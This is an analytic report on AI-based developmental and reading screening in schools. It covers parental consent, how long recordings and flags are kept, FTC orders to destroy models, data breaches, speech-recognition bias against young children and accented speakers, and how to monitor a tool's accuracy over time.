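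Researchers have worried for decades about requiring parents to opt in. When Congress told school districts in 2002 to adopt policies on notifying parents about sensitive surveys, researchers feared the change could cripple some of their work (Education Week, 2002). New Hampshire has since compromised. Its schools need a parent's signature for non-academic surveys in general, but may use an opt-out for the national Youth Risk Behavior Survey (New Hampshire Department of Education, *Non-Academic Surveys*). That exception is reasonable because the survey is meant to describe teenagers as a whole, and missing pupils would distort the results. The reason to include everyone in a screening programme is instead that each missing child might need help.

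Participation varies so much that knowing a programme is opt-in isn't enough to predict how many children it will reach. Autism questionnaires work much like an opt-in because a parent has to fill them in. In Iceland's trial, 63% of the children in the screening group took part, compared with 99% of the families approached in the American early learning programmes. If children with a language disorder are as likely to take part as the others, then at Iceland's rate the single assessment of 1,000 kindergartners would find about 37 of the 70 who have the disorder, with 58 false alarms. At the American rate, it would find 59, with 92 false alarms.

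That assumption may be wrong, and Iceland's trial included too few autistic children to settle it. A school could learn more by phoning a sample of the families who didn't reply. If most of them say yes, the problem is the school's paperwork, which it can fix without switching to opt-out consent.

Opt-out also fails in ways that participation rates don't show. A 99% participation rate might mean that parents are happy with the assessment, or that almost none of them knew about it. Parents in New Mexico couldn't object to software they hadn't heard of. The U.S. Department of Education found in July 2026 that Burlington Public Schools had ignored parents' requests to opt their children out. The Education Commission of the States' *Measuring Students' Mental Health While Protecting Their Privacy* cites a 2021 survey that found some school counsellors had unintentionally broken the law by asking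 about sensitive topics without first telling parents.

A school can set different defaults for testing and recording. It could give every child a short scheduled test unless a parent objects, as California does, and use continuous recording only for children whose parents have agreed to it. A child whose parents never reply would then still be screened, but would not be continuously recorded.

### What parents think of AI screening

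Parents who have struggled to get a diagnosis tend to find AI appealing. *Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Powered Tools for Early Autism Screening in Egypt* (Yogarajah, Metwally and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups with 28 health workers and 21 parents of autistic children aged six or under. The parents stressed speed and easier access, while the health workers worried more about reliability, cultural fit and control of the data. Participants generally wanted AI to support clinicians rather than replace them, and raised concerns about security, consent and software whose results can't be explained.

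These parents aren't typical of the parents a school would ask. All had a child with a confirmed diagnosis, and the researchers found them through clinics, special schools and autism groups. None was recruited as the parent of a child whom software had wrongly flagged. The researchers also gave participants a note on how AI reaches its decisions, which included the words "it's not just a random guess". The note was meant to help people follow the discussion, but it was also reassuring, and a note about false alarms might have led to a different discussion.

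Oh and colleagues interviewed ten American parents about AI in children's play. These parents were warier, and worried that they wouldn't be able to manage their children's use of it. This is a problem for consent too, because each new product gives parents another notice to read and more settings to check. Parents will answer less carefully if a school asks them about ten products separately than if it asks about two.

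Neither study covered software that assesses a whole class all year. Support for a quick autism check at a clinic, where a parent has come for help, isn't evidence of support for such software.

### Keeping permission alive

Parents who give permission once, at enrolment, soon forget what they agreed to. The simplest remedy is to let permission expire each summer and ask again, with a short account of what the software recorded, what it flagged and what has changed. Permission should also end when the purpose changes, so that parents who agreed to a reading test aren't treated as having agreed to an autism screener the company adds later. Utah already bars a district from relying on consent that another district obtained before a child moved.

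Requiring families to renew their permission every year reduces participation. If 90% of those taking part return the form each year, only 73% are left after three renewals. This is a serious objection if children whose permission lapses get no screening at all, but much less serious if they go back to the scheduled test.

Schools should also ask for consent to different uses separately. The Illinois guidance that Franczek summarises treats permission to take part in a screening as legally distinct from consent to use, store, disclose or act on the results. For AI, schools should also ask whether the child's data may be used for training. A parent might gladly let software assess her son but not want his voice used to improve a company's product. If the form has only one box, she can't agree to the assessment without also agreeing to training. His data should be used for training only if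 she opts in, and her choice shouldn't affect his assessment. Too few families with accents unfamiliar to the software may then agree, but a company that needs their recordings can explain why and pay for them in a separate project, away from the classroom.

Permission is also easier to give when schools ask for less. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FAQs* suggests that schools drop sensitive survey questions that don't serve the survey's purpose. Schools using assessment software could similarly switch off every inference they have no plan to act on.

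Finally, real consent requires an alternative as good as the software. A child whose parents refuse the software should be tested by a trained person, get her results just as soon and have the same chance of extra help. California already requires a similar alternative for children who can't take any approved test in a language they know. Schools there must look instead at the child's developmental history, education and progress in reading. A district that can't spare the staff time for an alternative should admit that its families aren't really free to refuse.

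### How a district could tell that consent is real

A high rate of agreement proves very little about whether parents gave informed consent, so a district would need to test that directly. It could telephone a random sample of parents a month after they signed and ask them to explain in their own words what the software records, what a flag means and how to stop it. With 100 parents, the result would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. If half of them can't answer, the district doesn't have informed consent.

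The district could learn more by sending the usual form to a randomly chosen half of its families and sending the other half a version that adds the expected number of false alarms and a plain statement about training. With about 200 families in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 80%. A large fall would mean that many parents had agreed to the usual form only because of what it left out.

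A district could use its records to check whether parents were free to refuse. It could compare how long children wait for an evaluation, and how many get extra help, according to whether their parents agreed. If children whose parents refused still wait six months longer after the district allows for other differences between the families, those families are being penalized for refusing. An outside auditor could test whether parents can withdraw consent by arranging for a few volunteers to do so in the middle of the year, then checking whether the recordings stopped and the company deleted the old ones. The auditor should also check whether any children refused. If no four-year-old has refused in a year of assessments, the most likely explanation is that nobody gave them the chance.

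## How long recordings, scores and flags should be kept

When a parent withdraws consent and the company deletes the child's recordings, other data about the child usually remain. The software has already turned each recording into measures, such as a count of pauses, and used them to calculate a score. That score may have led to a flag in the child's school file, and the company may have used the recordings to train a newer version of the software.

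| What is kept | Who wants it, and why | What deleting it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Companies, to improve the software; parents and auditors, to check it | Nobody can replay the child's words or make a voiceprint from them, but nobody can check the score either |
| Extracted measures | Companies and researchers, to recalculate scores without the audio | Removes a detailed profile of how the child speaks, but not the score |
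| Scores | Teachers, to follow progress; states, to compare schools | Old results stop colouring new judgements, but the record of progress is lost |
| Flags in the child's file | Schools, to arrange help and show that they did | Removes the label, unless somebody has already acted on it or passed it on |
| Software trained on the data | Companies, because it is their product | Removes the recordings' influence, along with a tool that schools may be using |

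The dispute in New Mexico was mostly about recordings, which reveal the most. But a flag probably has more effect on how adults treat a child, and Albuquerque's 48-hour limit applies only to recordings.

### Why deleting a recording doesn't change the model

Suppose a model marks a five-year-old's "wabbit" as a reading mistake, but a person labelling the training data has marked it as correct. The training program measures the gap between the two answers and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to make the gap smaller. It then moves on to another child's recording, starting from the adjusted parameters. Once training is over, the model works without the recordings, and the company could erase them all without changing the parameters.

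The company also can't simply reverse the adjustment that a child's recording made to the model, because every later adjustment built on it. The only certain way to remove the recording's influence is to train the model again without it. A faster method is to divide the training data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that one withdrawal means retraining only one of the 20. But each model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate, and the method saves little retraining if many families withdraw. Sixty withdrawals scattered at random would affect about 95% of the parts (1 − 0.95^60).

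One child's recordings have a tiny effect on the trained model. A 20-minute session is about one part in 300,000 of the 100,000 hours of speech in Amira's training collection. The main exception is memorisation, since Addae and colleagues note that language models can memorise sensitive details from their training data and later reveal them. A model that only marks words right or wrong has far fewer ways to reveal such details than a chatbot. Most parents who object to training therefore have a stronger complaint about fairness than about exposure, because a company has profited from their child's voice without asking them.

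### Orders to destroy models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to take that profit away. In 2022 it settled a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies collected children's data without parents' permission and kept it indefinitely. The settlement required them to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* explains that destroying the algorithms stops a company from benefiting later from data it should not have had. In this first case there may have been no algorithm to destroy. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody alleged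 that Kurbo trained one on the data.

In 2023 Edmodo became the first education company to receive such an order. It ran virtual classrooms that an estimated 600,000 American children under 13 used in 2020. According to the FTC, it used pupils' data for advertising and tried to make teachers responsible for getting parents' consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces COPPA Settlement Against Ed Tech Provider* reports that Edmodo had 60 days to destroy data for which it had obtained neither parental consent nor a school's authorisation. The order in *United States v. Edmodo, LLC* also covers any model developed "in whole or in part" with such data, so a company could have to delete a model because a few of the recordings used to train it were improperly obtained. The order had little practical effect on Edmodo, which had already closed its American operations, and the FTC suspended the $6 million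 penalty because the company couldn't pay.

The order exempts models built with a school's authorisation, so it is a weak precedent for parents whose school or state authorised the recordings. Those parents would first have to show that the authorisation didn't cover training.

Another 2023 case concerned Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, the technology most like a classroom speech tool. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it failed to remove transcripts from all its databases. The recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon had to pay $25 million, and the order barred it from creating or improving any product with recordings that customers had asked it to delete. The terms the FTC announced did not require Amazon to destroy models it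 had already trained.

A school that depends on a screener could also lose it in the middle of the year because of these orders. The school can reduce that risk by requiring the company to log which recordings went into each version of the software.

### What the law requires

Since April 2026, companies have had to comply with the amended rule under COPPA, the American privacy law for children under 13. eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements* lets a company keep a child's personal information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the specific purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The company must also publish a written policy that states why it collects the data, its business need for keeping the data and when it will delete the data.

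The ban still lets a company keep data to improve its product if it discloses that purpose, as the FTC explained in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). The agency had proposed to forbid keeping data for a "secondary purpose", but dropped the phrase after an advertising trade group asked whether it would include improving a product. A speech company could therefore announce that it keeps recordings for five years to improve its scoring. To object, the FTC would have to argue that five years was longer than necessary. The FTC seems to prefer shorter periods. Its settlements let Edmodo keep children's data for at most a year, and Kurbo for a year after the child last uses the app.

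The amended rule treats a voiceprint as personal information even if the company never uses it to identify anyone. Companies had wanted the rule to cover only identifiers actually used to identify someone, but the FTC thought this might encourage them to collect sensitive data and keep it for later. However, the FTC dropped a proposal to cover all "data derived from voice data", because some of that data can't identify a child. A count of pauses is therefore not a biometric identifier, though it is probably still personal information if the company stores it under a pupil's name.

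Under an exception to the rule, a company can record a child without parental consent if it uses the audio only to answer the child's request, deletes it immediately afterward and collects no other personal information. The exception came from an FTC policy on speech that replaces typing, such as a spoken search. A language screener hardly fits that description, since it assesses how a child speaks and files the result under her name.

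COPPA binds companies, so it doesn't limit how long a public school keeps a flag in its own system. De Mooy, Jerome and Kasschau (2017) observe that laws often require organisations to keep data for a set period rather than to dispose of it. FERPA, the federal student-records law, requires neither for most records, but it forbids a school to destroy a record while a parent's request to see it is pending. It also lets parents ask the school to correct a misleading record, and add a statement to the file if the school refuses. Special-education law lets parents have records destroyed once the school no longer needs them, apart from basic facts such as grades and attendance. But a false alarm that never led to an evaluation may not count as a special-education record.

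European law is stricter. Under the GDPR, organisations may keep data that identifies a person only for as long as their purpose requires. People also have a right to erasure, which Canada's federal privacy law does not explicitly provide, as Addae and colleagues note. A large exception covers data that an organisation needs for a public task set by law, which is the usual legal basis for a European school, so a parent can object to an old flag but can't simply order the school to remove it. How far the right applies to a trained model is also unsettled. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in December 2024 that authorities must judge case by case whether a model still contains personal data.

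### What happened to data that schools and companies kept

In December 2024 a hacker used stolen login details to enter a support portal run by PowerSchool, a company that stores records for schools across North America. Prosecutors later said more than 60 million students were affected. In Toronto, some of the stolen records dated back to 1985, so they concerned adults who had left school decades earlier. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for a promise to delete the data, but a few months later school districts received new extortion demands. The company had no way to get the stolen data back, but any records it had deleted before the breach would have been safe.

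A breach at Illuminate Education, another American company, exposed data on 10.1 million students, including health-related information. The FTC alleged that one of the company's vendors had warned it about security weaknesses almost two years earlier. The final order, from June 2026, requires Illuminate to delete data it does not need and to follow a public schedule for deleting the rest. The privacy group EPIC had asked for stricter limits during the public comment period, and the FTC adopted many of its recommendations (*FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education*, 2026).

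Schools can also expose stored data by accident. The Hechinger Report describes how reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kinds of writing set off alerts in Gaggle, the student safety monitoring software. Officials sent them links to almost 3,500 sensitive documents with students' names still on them, not realising that anyone with a link could open the document without a password. The documents included poems and essays as well as writing about suicide, eating disorders and abuse, and at least six students may have been outed to school officials. Many of the alerts were false alarms, but Gaggle had saved screenshots of those too.

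Gaggle now requires a login to view screenshots more than 72 hours old. Newer ones open without a login because, Gaggle says, emergency contacts need quick access on their phones. This limits access to older screenshots but does not delete them.

Save Seattle Schools' *Mental health records belonging to middle schoolers in Seattle Public Schools exposed* (2024), a post on a community blog, reports that the district had released identifiable records from a mental health screening assessment to third parties. The assessment scored children and sorted them by urgency, and the records may have covered six years. A blog is weaker evidence than a regulator's findings, but the post shows why scores can be as sensitive as recordings, since an outsider needs no special software or training to understand that a named child scored badly on a mental health test.

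In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, kept a list of about 420 schoolchildren it thought might turn to crime. The list drew on grades and attendance from the school district and histories of abuse from the state's child-welfare agency, and families did not know about it. The office said it used the information to offer children support. Deleting old data would have done little to prevent this use of school records, because a school needs current grades and attendance to teach. The district would have had to refuse the sheriff access, or allow it only for a named purpose. A developmental flag needs the same limits on access while the school is still acting on it.

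### When deletion destroys the evidence

These cases favour deleting data early, but a parent who doubts a flag may need the recording. Suppose a five-year-old fails a sentence-recall test because four words are missing from the software's transcript, and her mother thinks she said them quietly. The transcript can't show whether she did, because it contains only the words the software detected. In the test of AutoRSR described earlier, nearly all the disagreements were over recordings that the software had failed and people had passed, and researchers could discover this only because they still had the audio.

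If recordings are deleted after 48 hours, the recording will often be gone before a parent hears about the score. California gives schools up to 45 days to report screening results. FERPA would stop a school from destroying a recording that a parent had asked to see, but a parent who hasn't heard about the score won't know to ask.

Deleting records can also weaken other families' cases. The Spokesman-Review reports that Washington State's education office was destroying old special-education decisions. Kathy George, a lawyer who represents families, relied heavily on a 2017 decision that had disappeared from the office's website. An open-government group wanted the state to keep such decisions permanently. The case for keeping rulings, which the state could publish without names, is much stronger than the case for keeping recordings of children's voices. But a company or school that deletes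 everything may also be destroying evidence of its own mistakes.

A parent contesting a single score often doesn't need the recording, because the school can have a person test the child again. The new test answers the parent's main question, whether the child needs help now, but it won't prove that the software's original score was wrong. Researchers studying whether the software misjudges children with a particular accent do need recordings, but only from a sample of children.

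### Ways to keep less, and what they cost

For most of the possible compromises, there is no record of how well they work. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most risks, researchers had proposed protections but not built them. They had evaluated even fewer than they had built, and the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than whether children were safer.

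A school could analyse speech on its own computers and save only the score, much as the Buffalo institute plans to do. A company that never receives the audio can't leak it or train on it. But the analysis will be less accurate or slower, and the school has to maintain and secure the computers itself. If the software discards the audio at once, nobody can re-score a child after the company finds a fault.

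Another option is to delete recordings quickly by default and keep a small sample for audits from families who have agreed. In a district that records 10,000 pupils once a month for nine months of the year, or about 500 each school day, a company that kept everything until the end of a four-year contract would hold 360,000 recordings. If it deleted recordings after 48 hours and kept an audit sample of 500, it would hold about 1,500 at any time. This has two drawbacks: families who agree may differ from those who don't, and the sample is no use to a parent whose child isn't in it.

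The district could help that parent by keeping recordings for four weeks, long enough to send out results and hear objections, but it would hold about 10,000 at a time. If it kept only flagged recordings that long and deleted the rest after 48 hours, it would hold about 2,400, assuming the software flags 15% of them, as in the earlier example of a single assessment. Keeping only flagged recordings for four weeks protects parents who dispute a flag, but not those who believe the software should have flagged their child. The recordings kept longest would also be the ones that suggest a problem.

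Flags could expire unless a full evaluation confirms them. With the example tool's 90% specificity and one assessment a year, about 47% of children without the disorder would have at least one false flag on file after six years if errors were independent, and about 31% if half the errors recurred in the same children every year. If every unconfirmed flag expired after a year, only about 10% would have one at any time. But a flag might expire while a child is still waiting to be seen. In Iceland, the average wait between referral and diagnosis was 19 months, so the countdown to expiry should stop once a school has referred the child.

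An expired flag can also be evidence. American schools have a legal duty to look for children with disabilities, and parents generally have two years to bring a complaint after they learn, or should have learned, that a school failed to do so. If the school has deleted the flag, parents may be unable to show that it had a warning and ignored it. A school could hide expired flags from teachers but keep them for a few more years in a log that parents can ask to see, though it would then have another sensitive database to protect.

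Under independent custody, a body that neither sells the software nor uses its results, such as a university, would keep the recordings. The company could test its software there without taking copies of the recordings, and a parent could ask to hear her child's recording. The state would probably have to pay the custodian's staff, or the company would through a fee. A custodian serving many districts would attract hackers, as PowerSchool did, so it should hold small samples and delete them on a schedule too.

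Each of these arrangements depends on someone checking that the data have been deleted, and reading the company's privacy policy isn't enough. Sigalapalli, Liang and Crivellaro (2026), in *ChildAI-Gov*, built an AI system that scores education software's policies against children's rights, and it rated none of 57 policies fully compliant. They also compared what such a system can detect with what experts had found in an audit of AI tools. About two-thirds of the experts' findings rested on evidence that no policy document contains, such as where data went, how the product behaved or what people said about it. The audit covered only two tools, so the proportion could be quite different for speech screeners.

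Amazon's customers were assured that they could delete their recordings, and Albuquerque received a certificate that the company had done so. A certificate alone doesn't prove deletion, and an inspector would need access to the company's databases, transcripts and backups to check it. A single district may struggle to negotiate that access, but a state buying a reading test for all its schools could make it a condition of the contract.

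## Whether a tool stays accurate for other children and in later years

A tool's accuracy figures come from the children its developers tested, in the year they tested them. A school that buys the tool will use it on other children, and those children, their classrooms and the software will keep changing. Accuracy across groups and accuracy over time are therefore one problem, because in both cases the tool scores children who differ from those its developers built it on.

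The earlier example of 1,000 kindergartners shows how differences between groups can change a tool's overall accuracy over time. Suppose 200 of the children have an accent that the software handles badly, so its specificity is 75% for them and about 94% for the other 800, which averages to the 90% the company advertises. If the language disorder is equally common in both groups, those 200 children get about half of the 93 false alarms. A flag is right 20% of the time for them and 51% of the time for the others. If the district then redraws its boundaries and children with that accent become 47% of the class, overall specificity falls to 85%, even though the software scores each child exactly as before.

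### Whose speech the software mishears

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. The rate is much higher for young children, the group schools most want to screen. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025) reports that a medium-sized version of Whisper, with no extra training on children's speech, had an error rate of 39% at ages four to seven, 14% at eight to ten and 15% at eleven to fifteen.

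Extra training on children's speech reduces errors but doesn't close the gap between younger and older children. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) reports that such training cut the error rate of a reading app in Bambara, a language of Mali, from 56% to 29% for children under ten. That was still well above the rate for older children, and all the readers in the app's trial in Bamako schools were ten or older.

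Some newer results are much better. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites two studies of preschool classrooms in which the error rate for children was 15% and 18%, not far above the rate for adults in the same studies. DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti* reports that the winners of one part of a 2026 competition more than halved the error rate of the best existing model for children. But that part rewarded software for transcribing what a child meant to say and leaving out the mistakes and stumbles that a language screener needs to count. The winners of a separate part, which covered the sounds children actually made, improved on the organisers' reference model by 49%.

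Accents and second languages add to the problem. The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle With Children's Voices* cites a 2023 study in which an older version of Whisper had an error rate of nearly 80% for German children speaking English, compared with 7% for American children reading a book aloud. Current software probably does better, but *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) found that studies consistently report worse results for non-native speakers and people with regional accents. One study found worse recognition for people whose first language uses tones to distinguish words. A district that has checked its software on Spanish speakers therefore can't assume it works for Vietnamese speakers.

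*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) examined software that transcribes individual speech sounds and found higher error rates for some ethnic groups and accents. Error rates fell when the researchers allowed for acceptable variations in pronunciation, but the differences between groups mostly remained, so strict marking doesn't seem to explain the gaps.

The most relevant test for a speech screener is whether it accepts sounds that a child has pronounced correctly. *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings of 147 typically developing Spanish-English bilingual children aged three to seven. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 24% of the correct sounds and Microsoft's Azure pronunciation tool rejected 29%. Both rejected about 6% for adult actors reading from a script. Every recording of a child contained at least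 one real mistake, so the children's rates might be lower in ordinary speech. Extra training on artificial speech brought the best models' rejection rates below 3% for the actors but only to about 22% for the children.

A tool can be among the best for the people it was built for and still be nearly useless for others. This also happens when a model trained on children is used with adults. BabAR, which was trained only on children's speech, wrongly rejected 29% of the children's correct sounds and 71% of the adults'.

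Some of the apparent errors are disagreements between people, so a tool's error rate depends partly on who marked the test. Shi and colleagues had trained annotators re-mark 100 recordings from an older collection of children's speech. The annotators found and gave the same label to only about 69% of the mistakes that the original annotators had recorded.

In screening, accurate transcription matters most for children with speech disorders. *Finding My Voice* (2025) reports an error rate of 84% for a group of these children, but attributes much of it to the material, which consisted of word sequences that did not form sentences. In *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on autism assessment interviews recorded at one clinic in Michigan and tested it on interviews recorded at a hospital in Cincinnati.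 The error rate, which also counted words credited to the wrong speaker, was 35% for the children and 8% for the adults. It was about 33% for children with few signs of autism and about 40% for those with marked signs, though there were only 42 recordings of the latter.

Speech recognition errors can make a screener look more accurate than it is. If the software gets more words wrong for children with a disorder, and each wrong word lowers the score, it will flag many of them partly because of its own transcription errors. It will also flag children without a disorder whose accents it transcribes poorly, and the published accuracy will not reflect this unless the developers tested enough of these children.

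Developers of autism tools have rarely checked whether their tools are equally accurate for different groups of children. Of the 16 tools that Arslan and Gül reviewed, only SenseToKnow, the tablet app for toddlers, had shown stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity. There were no published results by family income or language for any of the tools. When groups are small, accuracy can easily appear stable despite a real difference between them. For example, if a group includes 15 autistic children and a tool flags 13 of them, its sensitivity is 87%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

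### What changes from one year to the next

A tool can become less accurate when a district starts using it with younger children, even if the software stays the same. Albuquerque, for example, extended Amira to four-year-olds, whose speech is generally harder to recognize. A tool validated on first graders could produce many more false alarms in pre-kindergarten, and a district that looked only at the total number of flags might conclude that four-year-olds have more problems.

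The base rate can change too. Liu and colleagues cite a report that the share of children whom assessments identified as having a speech disorder rose from about 9% before the Covid-19 pandemic to 21% in 2022. Some of that rise may be due to a change in which children got assessed. But if the share of children with the need in the example class doubled from 7% to 14%, the positive predictive value would rise from 39% to 58%, and a tool that reports probabilities would underestimate them for almost every child.

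A tool can also become less accurate because the definition of a need changes. For decades, many clinicians diagnosed a language disorder only when a child's language lagged behind her other abilities. In 2017 an international panel of experts dropped that requirement and recommended the term "developmental language disorder". Software trained on older diagnoses may have learned not to flag children whose language and other abilities were both weak. Some of those children have the disorder under the newer definition, so the software would now miss them without any change in its scores.

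New equipment can matter even more. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested speech recognition on two sets of recordings of Dutch children. The best model had an error rate of 5.5% on the first and 70% on the second, which had more noise, a variety of microphones and many beginning readers. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it suggests how far accuracy could fall if a school replaced its headsets with its tablets' built-in microphones, or moved the test from a quiet office to the back of a classroom.

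A software update can help some children and harm others, as the retraining of Whisper showed. The effect was larger in a small version of the model. Its error rate fell from 16% to 7% on recordings of children telling stories, similar to those Liu and colleagues used for the retraining, but rose from 18% to 30% on recordings of children talking to a science tutor. A company that tested only on the stories would have missed this increase.

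An update that makes a screener's scores more accurate can also make it miss children who have a disorder. AutoRSR's scores, for example, were three points lower than human scorers'. If a better speech recogniser removed that gap and the threshold stayed the same, the test would flag fewer children and miss some with a disorder whom the old version had flagged only because its scores were too low. The developer would need to reset the threshold with every such update.

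In April 2020, drift led the University of Michigan's hospital to switch off software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and the software was issuing false alerts. Arslan and Gül's review contains no data on whether any children's tool stayed accurate after its release. New Mexico's legislators raised that question about Amira.

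### When help looks like a false alarm

A screener that works well can seem to get worse because the children it flags receive help. Suppose the need in the example is a reading difficulty, and the software flags 153 children, 60 of them correctly. The school gives all 153 extra teaching. By the summer, 20 of the 60 have caught up, and they pass the reading test that the district uses to judge the software. The district therefore counts only 40 of the 153 flags as correct, and the measured positive predictive value is 26% instead of 39%.

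If the company retrained the software on those records, the software would learn that children like the 20 don't have a reading difficulty, and the next version would flag fewer of them. Those children would then miss the teaching that had worked for the 20. This problem would be worse when the teaching works better. It should be smaller for developmental language disorder, which usually lasts, than for a reading delay that a term of good teaching can fix.

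Records of children the tool did not flag are also misleading. If the tool misses a child who has a developmental or learning need and nobody evaluates that child, the miss is counted as a correct result, as in the Israeli study of health records. If the company retrains the software on these records, it trains the new version to repeat the old version's misses.

To avoid both problems, specialists would have to evaluate children before the extra help starts, including some the tool didn't flag. The company would train the tool only on those evaluations, not on how the children were doing in the summer. If a school has too little help for every flagged child, it could draw lots among those with similar needs, which is a reasonably fair way to decide who goes first. The children who had to wait would show how flagged children do without the help.

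### What a school sees when accuracy slips

If the example tool's specificity falls from 90% to 85%, it still flags 60 of the 70 children with the disorder, but false alarms rise from 93 to about 140, and the positive predictive value falls from 39% to 30%. The school sees only that the total number of flags has risen from 153 to 199.

The tool would also flag 199 children if it were as accurate as ever but 132 children had the disorder instead of 70. It would flag about 112 of them correctly and 87 others by mistake. In that case the school should hire more specialists. But if the tool has become less accurate, more specialists would mostly spend their time clearing children who have no disorder.

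Waiting for complaints won't show whether a tool stays accurate. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough for monitoring health software. Parents are even less able than patients to notice a problem, since a parent can't tell from one child's flag that the false alarm rate has risen by half. The table lists four checks that a school, a state or a company could use instead.

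| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring a fixed set of recordings after each update | Changes in the software | Changes in the children, the microphones or the definition of the need |
| Automatic alarms on incoming recordings | New microphones, more noise, a different mix of ages or languages | Changed definitions, the effect of help, and whether a change affects accuracy |
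| Full evaluation of random samples of flagged and unflagged children | Real changes in accuracy, whatever the cause | Small changes, and any change until the evaluations are finished |
| Comparing scores with evaluation results for each group | Scores that mean different things for different groups | Problems in groups too small to analyse, or that the specialists' own bias hides |

Re-scoring the same recordings is the easiest way to check an update, because any difference in the scores must come from the software. This requires a sample of recordings kept with families' consent. The company should not have access to the sample, because it could tune its software to those recordings. Partly for this reason, Shi and colleagues plan to keep their recordings of children private and use them to test future models. The families had agreed to let the researchers test commercial software with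 the recordings, but not to publish them.

Alarms on incoming recordings compare features such as loudness, background noise and length with those of the recordings on which the developer tested the tool. They could detect a new microphone within days, before any child had a full evaluation. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to monitoring heart software, recommends distinguishing technical changes like this from changes in the mix of patients. It also recommends setting minimum sample sizes and reviewing performance monthly, and more closely after an update, which the company can first release to a few sites.

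These two checks narrow down the cause of the 199 flags. If the fixed recordings get the same scores as last year, the software hasn't changed. If the new recordings sound like the old ones, the microphones probably aren't the cause either. The remaining possibility is a difference in the children, and only full evaluations can show whether more of them have the disorder.

If specificity has slipped to 85%, about 30% of flagged children will have the disorder, but if need has risen, about 56% will. The district would have an 80% chance of telling the two explanations apart if it evaluated about 30 flagged children chosen at random, which most districts could manage.

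The drop is harder to detect when the district has no specific alternative explanation to test. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in predictive value from 39% to 30%, the district would need to evaluate about 220 flagged children, more than the tool flags in a year. If the original 39% were also estimated from a sample, the district would need to evaluate about 440 in each year it compared.

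Missed children are even harder to count. In the example, about 10 of the 847 unflagged children have the disorder, or 1.2%. If sensitivity fell from 85% to 70%, that share would rise to about 2.4%. A sample of 100 unflagged children would be expected to include one affected child before the change and two after it, which is too small a difference to detect. Detecting the change reliably would take more than 800 evaluations, nearly one for every unflagged child. The district could get a better estimate by sampling more heavily from children who scored just short of a flag, since most missed children are likely to be in that group, and then adjusting the results for the uneven sampling. Districts using the same software could also combine their samples.

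Comparing scores with results for each group shows whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match the true probabilities. They should be calibrated for English learners, girls and four-year-olds separately. *SMART*, a template for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan that checks calibration and accuracy by group every quarter and requires the developer to validate the model again if the base rate shifts by more than 10%. A school would need to adapt that trigger, because chance alone could often set it off. Among 1,000 children, a rise from 70 affected to 78 is an increase of more than 10%, but a change at least that large, up or down, would occur by chance in roughly one year in three.

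A tool can also be well calibrated for a group, but against the wrong standard. Clinicians under-detect autism in girls, so software that agrees perfectly with their diagnoses will miss the same girls. Evaluators who examine the children in a monitoring sample should therefore use an assessment designed to detect signs that clinicians often overlook.

None of these checks works unless the people running it have the information they need. The company knows which version of the software scored a child and what the recording sounded like, while the school knows what the full evaluation found. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that storing data separately may limit monitoring in medicine, and a school's data are at least as scattered. A district could solve part of the problem by saving the software's version number with every score.

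### Frozen software and software that keeps learning

Software that is frozen, or "locked", gives the same score to the same recording until its maker releases a new version, while adaptive software changes as it is used. Most medical AI in use is effectively locked, according to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that adaptive software can compensate for changes in patients and equipment that gradually make a fixed model less accurate. For example, a speech screener that kept learning might adjust to a school's new microphones or to an accent that had been rare in its training data.

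The argument for freezing the software is stronger when it assesses children continuously. A teacher who compares a child's scores in October and March needs both to mean the same thing. If an update in January removed the three-point gap in AutoRSR's scores, every child would seem to have gained three points by spring, even one who had made no progress. Software that learned continuously would make scores harder to compare every week. It would also be exposed to the feedback from successful help, and there would be no fixed version to test.

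Freezing the software removes only one source of drift, so a frozen tool can still lose accuracy and needs just as much monitoring. The sensible compromise is to update the software at set times, test each new version on a fixed set of recordings, and score children with both versions for a few weeks so that teachers can convert old scores into new ones.

The FDA has a procedure for updates of this kind to medical devices. Normally, a device's maker may need fresh authorisation before making a significant change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker asks for approval of certain future changes when it first applies. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* summarises the final guidance of August 2025, which calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact.

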